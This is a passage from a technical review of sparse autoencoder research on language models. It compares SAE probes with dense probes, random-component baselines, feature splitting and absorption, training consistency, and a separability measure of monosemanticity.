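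Many newer SAEs are trained without an L1 penalty. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest latents on each input, BatchTopK fixes the average number over a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. With these designs, the only L1 penalty in a probing experiment comes from the probe.

### SAE probes on 113 tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues wanted to know whether SAEs help with a practical task, and chose probing because latents should have an advantage there. The tasks in their 113 datasets included predicting whether a historical figure was a politician, whether a headline appeared on the front page, and whether a sentence was grammatical. They used the embedding of each text's last token in layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B, and public SAEs with roughly 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents.

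For each task, they ranked the latents by class-mean difference, kept the top 16 or 128 and fitted an L1-penalised logistic regression to those. Most of the selection happened in the ranking step, since the L1 penalty could only remove latents from an already short list. The competing methods, which used the original embedding, were logistic regression with a ridge penalty, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

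The researchers then selected the method with the highest validation AUC for each task, and compared the test AUC of their selections with and without SAE probes among the options. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, they selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC.

Each extra probe can make the result worse, because it may score best on the validation texts by luck and then do worse on the test texts. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that this puts SAE probes at some disadvantage, since they added several SAE probes at once. But the best SAE probe also did worse on average when they compared it directly with the best baseline.

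SAE probes might help more when data are poor, so the researchers tried training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples, class proportions from 5 to 95 per cent, and training sets with up to half the labels flipped. None of these conditions produced an average gain. In some, the imaginary person chose SAE probes for as many as 40 tasks, but with very small training sets this was mainly because several methods tied with perfect validation scores and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAEs. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B also gave no gain in any of the three conditions.

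The results for small training sets are the most informative about sparsity. Ng's theorem gives L1 probes an advantage when examples are few, so if a few latents matched each property well, SAE probes should have been clearly better with, say, 50 examples. They showed no gain. The latents may not match the properties, but it may also be that 50 examples are too few to pick the right latents out of 131,000, or that many of the properties are so easy to read that a dense probe also needs few examples.

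The curves of AUC against the number of latents are more useful than the comparison for judging how sparse a property is, because the comparison doesn't measure this directly. An SAE probe that always scored 0.01 below the dense probe would never help the imaginary person, but it could still show that 16 latents are nearly enough. As the number of latents increased from 1 to 512, the AUC rose sharply at a particular number for some tasks, but for most it climbed fairly smoothly. Most of these properties therefore don't seem to depend on just two or three latents.

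### Accurate latents with the wrong meaning

Some single latents did predict a property very well. One identified sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.999, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. They then tested the phrase in 15 other languages, and the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. The latent seems to represent the English phrase rather than the idea of a living room.

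SAE probes often did worse than dense logistic regression in tests like this, where the test texts differed systematically from the training texts. Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the probes relied on irrelevant latents, so they tried pruning them on three tasks:

1. Take the eight latents with the largest class-mean differences.
2. Have a language model describe each latent from texts that activate it.
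3. Ask a second model, OpenAI's o1, to rank the latents by how relevant their descriptions are.
4. Fit probes to the top one, two and so on up to eight, and test them on the altered texts.

Using one latent instead of eight raised the AUC by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a test of logical entailment. The main text reports that pruning also increased the AUC by 0.077 for recognising politicians, but this is almost certainly a mistake for "decreased". The same passage concludes that the task needs all eight latents, and the appendix and its figure caption both describe pruning as a failure on this task.

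Irrelevant latents were therefore only a small part of the problem. For "living room", pruning recovered 0.024 of a drop of more than 0.3. The descriptions weren't a reliable guide. The latent that o1 ranked last, which was described as responding to laboratory equipment, did slightly better on the French sentences than the living-room latent.

Other latents were accurate because of faults in the datasets. One had an AUC of 0.82 for distinguishing ChatGPT's writing from people's, but it fires mainly on punctuation. The ChatGPT texts in that dataset were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. Another latent had an AUC of at least 0.98 on four different tasks, three of which were about the topics of news articles. Kantamneni and colleagues attribute its success to differences in text length. One latent is enough for each of these four tasks, but that is not evidence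 that the SAE has a latent for the topic.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

An SAE that has learned very little about which directions matter can also get a good sparse-probing score. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used set of tests for SAEs, computes this score by selecting the one or five latents whose mean activations differ most between the classes, fitting a linear probe to them, and averaging the probe's accuracy over tasks such as recognising a person's profession, a text's language or a news story's topic. Guessing scores 0.5.

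Korznikov and colleagues measured this score for ordinary SAEs and for three versions with random parts.

- The *frozen decoder* has random directions that never change. Training adjusts only the encoder, which determines when each latent is active.
- The *soft-frozen decoder* also starts with random directions. Training can change them, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
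- The *frozen encoder* has random encoder weights that never change. Training adjusts only the threshold at which each latent becomes active and its direction in the decoder.

They trained each version on 500 million tokens. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 160 active latents.

| SAE | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12: one latent | five | Gemma-2-2B, layer 19: one latent | five | Llama-3-8B, layer 16: one latent | five |
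|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The trained SAEs had the highest score in every column. With one latent, their advantage was statistically significant in 21 of 30 comparisons, even though there were only three training runs of each kind. Korznikov and colleagues highlight the scores of 0.69 and 0.72 in the first column, but they overstate the result when they say that their baselines match trained SAEs.

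The three baselines are also random to different degrees. In the frozen decoder, the encoder still learns which texts should activate each latent, and a probe uses only those activations. In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions can also change substantially during training. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point (because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1), while two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

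The frozen encoder is the fairest test of how well a basis can score by chance, and the closest of the three to the rotated-basis control. Its latents respond to random directions in the embedding, yet the best one scores between 0.64 and 0.72. Guessing would score 0.5, so this is 62 to 80 per cent of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance, but this can't be the whole explanation. If all directions in the embedding had equal variance and the property lay along one of them, the best of 73,728 random directions would have a correlation of only about 0.09 with the property and classify about 54 per cent of texts correctly. A score of 0.64 or more suggests that these properties have large effects on the embedding, so that many directions correlate with them.

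A one-latent score of 0.72 is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has found a meaningful latent. The score's margin over an SAE trained on the same data with a frozen encoder is more informative. Here that margin was between 0.05 and 0.09, so the trained latents are better than random ones, but by much less than a comparison with guessing suggests.

Automatic descriptions don't solve the problem. Korznikov and colleagues had one language model describe each latent and tested whether another could use the description to predict which texts activate it. Accuracy was 0.90 for trained BatchTopK latents and 0.88 for the soft-frozen version. With the frozen encoder, about 30 per cent of latents still scored above 0.7.

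### Looking for features that are known to exist

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial embeddings whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the features and made each embedding by adding up about 20 of them. The SAEs had 3,200 latents with about 20 active at a time, so a perfect solution was possible. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity of more than 0.8 with it.

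When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Yet all four explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the embeddings, which would normally seem respectable. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features and the other three recovered almost none.

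These percentages depend heavily on the artificial data. Choi and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 768 dimensions and equally common features. TopK latents had an average similarity to the true features of 0.98 when there were 3,072 features, but only 0.18 when there were 12,288, although TopK had been the most successful design in the other experiment. Nobody knows which settings are most like a real language model, but both experiments show that an SAE can rebuild embeddings fairly well without finding the features that produced them.

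### Splitting and absorption

Latents that are easy to understand may still not correspond one-to-one with the properties that people label. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied two common reasons for this.

*Feature splitting* happens when a larger SAE replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones. Choi and colleagues give an example from CLIP. Their smaller dictionary (the set of learned directions) had one latent for golden retrievers, but a dictionary four times as large had six related ones, for such things as fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. These six overlapped only partly. For any two of them, 32 to 50 per cent of the images that activated at least one activated both.

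*Feature absorption* happens when a narrow latent replaces a broad latent on some of the inputs where the broad one should be active. Suppose an embedding contains a direction f whenever a text is French, and also a perpendicular direction p when a French text is about Paris, both of length 1. If the SAE has one latent for f and one for p, both are active with a value of 1 on French texts about Paris, and the L1 penalty is 2λ. If the second latent points along f + p instead, it can reconstruct the same embedding by itself with a value of √2, and the penalty is only 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the second solution, in which the French latent is inactive on French texts about Paris. Training an SAE that limits the number of active latents also favours this solution, because it uses one latent instead of two.

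Both processes increase the number of latents that a probe needs, but the accuracy curves have different shapes. The next table shows the share of French texts that the best probe can detect without false alarms in three SAEs. The first SAE has a single latent for French. The second has split it into five latents that each cover a fifth of French texts. The third has a general French latent, but four narrow latents have each absorbed 5 per cent of the texts.

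| Latents in the probe | One latent | Split into five | Four absorbed exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 100% | 40% | 85% |
| 3 | 100% | 60% | 90% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Splitting makes the property look spread out, although each latent may be easy to understand, as in the made-up layer B. Absorption is harder to notice. The probe does well with one latent whose strongest activations are all French, so a reader would probably label it "French" and never find out that it doesn't activate on Paris. Those gaps could be serious for someone using the latent as a monitor.

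Absorption might also help explain why SAEs with fewer active latents gave Kantamneni and colleagues worse probes, since stronger pressure towards sparsity makes absorption more likely. But such SAEs also lose more information from the embedding, which could also make the probes worse.

### Whether two training runs give the same latents

A short list of latents is less useful if training the SAE again would give a different list. Two SAEs that differ only in their random initial weights can learn quite different directions from the same data. This instability is more fundamental than the lasso's, because the coordinates themselves change, not just which ones are selected.

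Choi and colleagues try to fix this with Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning. They suspect that an SAE's encoder causes some of the inconsistency, because computing z in one step gives poor estimates, and training then adjusts the directions to suit those estimates. Their method replaces the encoder with a separate search for the best sparse code for each embedding, and refits each code as described earlier before updating the directions. It also penalises latents that are active together and point in nearly the same direction, which prevents near-copies.

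Consistency here is the average cosine similarity between latents paired across two training runs. It was 0.84 for the new method and about 0.71 for six kinds of SAE. On artificial data, methods with more consistent directions tended to recover the true features better (a correlation of 0.90), which is a reason to care about consistency even when the true features are unknown.

They then ran sparse probes on two image models and two small language models. The language models' scores are AUCs on the same 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues used. The image models' scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, so they aren't comparable with the language models' scores.

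| Model | One latent: new method | One latent: best SAE | Five latents: new method | Five latents: best SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (images) | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| DINOv2 (images) | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

With one latent, the new method did about as well as the best SAE, and with five it did slightly worse. Splitting could explain the gap with five, because the new method's latents tend to be narrower. For example, one SAE latent for beer bottles corresponded to five of the new method's latents, for features such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses.

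A large improvement in consistency made almost no difference to the sparse-probing score, so we can't use the score to tell whether another training run would produce the same latents. The method is also slower than an SAE, and nobody has yet tested it on models with billions of parameters.

### Evidence in favour of sparse autoencoders

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*. They found that SAE latents separated concepts better than the coordinates of two language models did. The detailed figures here are from an earlier preprint with the same title, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), which covers only Gemma-2-2B.

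Their measure compares how a coordinate's activations are distributed for each of K labelled concepts. Let H be the entropy of a distribution in bits, and let M be the average of the K distributions. The coordinate's separability is

√((H(M) − average H for one concept) / log₂ K).

A coordinate's separability is 0 if it behaves the same way for every concept and 1 if its distributions for different concepts don't overlap. If a coordinate that is either on or off is on for 90 per cent of positive film reviews and 10 per cent of negative ones, its separability is 0.73. If those figures are 60 and 40 per cent, it is 0.17.

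The average over all coordinates was higher for SAEs than for the model's own coordinates on all five datasets. On DBpedia, which has 14 categories of encyclopedia article, it rose from 0.41 to 0.62 with about 16,000 latents and 0.68 with about 65,000. On SST-2, a set of short film reviews, it rose from 0.18 to 0.39 with the smaller SAE but only to 0.22 with the larger one. More sparsity usually helped, but separability on SST-2 fell by 18 per cent when Fereidouni and colleagues reduced the number of active latents from 116 to 55.

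This measure has two problems as a test of monosemanticity. A coordinate with the value 1 for sport, 2 for business, 3 for politics and 4 for science would have a perfect score, although it responds to all four. Any coordinate that is active for only one concept also scores 1, so a latent that fires on a single text in the dataset gets that score whatever it means. Rarely active latents are common in SAEs but not among a model's own coordinates, so at least some of the increase may come from how rarely SAE latents fire.

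The experiments on changing the model's behaviour are harder to explain away. Fereidouni and colleagues reduced activations in proportion to how typical they were of one concept, to make the model fail on that concept and no other. This worked more precisely on SAE latents than on the model's own coordinates. But those coordinates came from the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, and Arora and colleagues had found that neurons could be as good as SAE latents for building circuits when measured in the right place.

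Probing may also be an unfair test of SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a network's true features might give probes only a small advantage, since a dense probe can already combine the embedding's coordinates. An SAE could therefore capture what a network represents very well without improving any probe. This is a strong objection to judging SAEs by the 113 tasks, but it isn't evidence that their latents are the true features.

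Some probing results are positive. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (2024) found that SAE probes did slightly better than dense probes at detecting text about biological weapons when the SAE probes used each latent's maximum over the whole text instead of its value on the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same approach on 60 of their datasets. SAE probes beat the last-token baseline on 19.6 per cent of them, compared with 2.2 per cent when both used only the last token. The share fell to 8.7 per cent once the dense probe could also combine information from the whole text. So most, but not all, of the advantage came from reading more tokens.

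In another experiment, wrong labels appeared to affect a single latent less than a dense probe. The latent responds to ungrammatical sentences, and many of the sentences it flagged in a standard grammar dataset were ungrammatical but labelled grammatical. A vote of three language models differed from the labels on 25 per cent of 1,000 sentences. On those sentences, the latent agreed with the vote more often than a dense probe did. But the two were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the latent must have done worse on those whose labels were right. A dense probe could also find mislabelled sentences.

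The best argument for SAEs may be that they don't need labels. An SAE produces a list of candidate features that people can browse, whereas a probe can only find a property someone has already thought of. The latent that fires on punctuation led Kantamneni and colleagues to an unexpected fault in their dataset. They later found the same fault by running a dense probe on ordinary text and checking which tokens activated it most. But they note that a dense probe gives only one direction for each property, while an SAE can separate several features that contribute to it.
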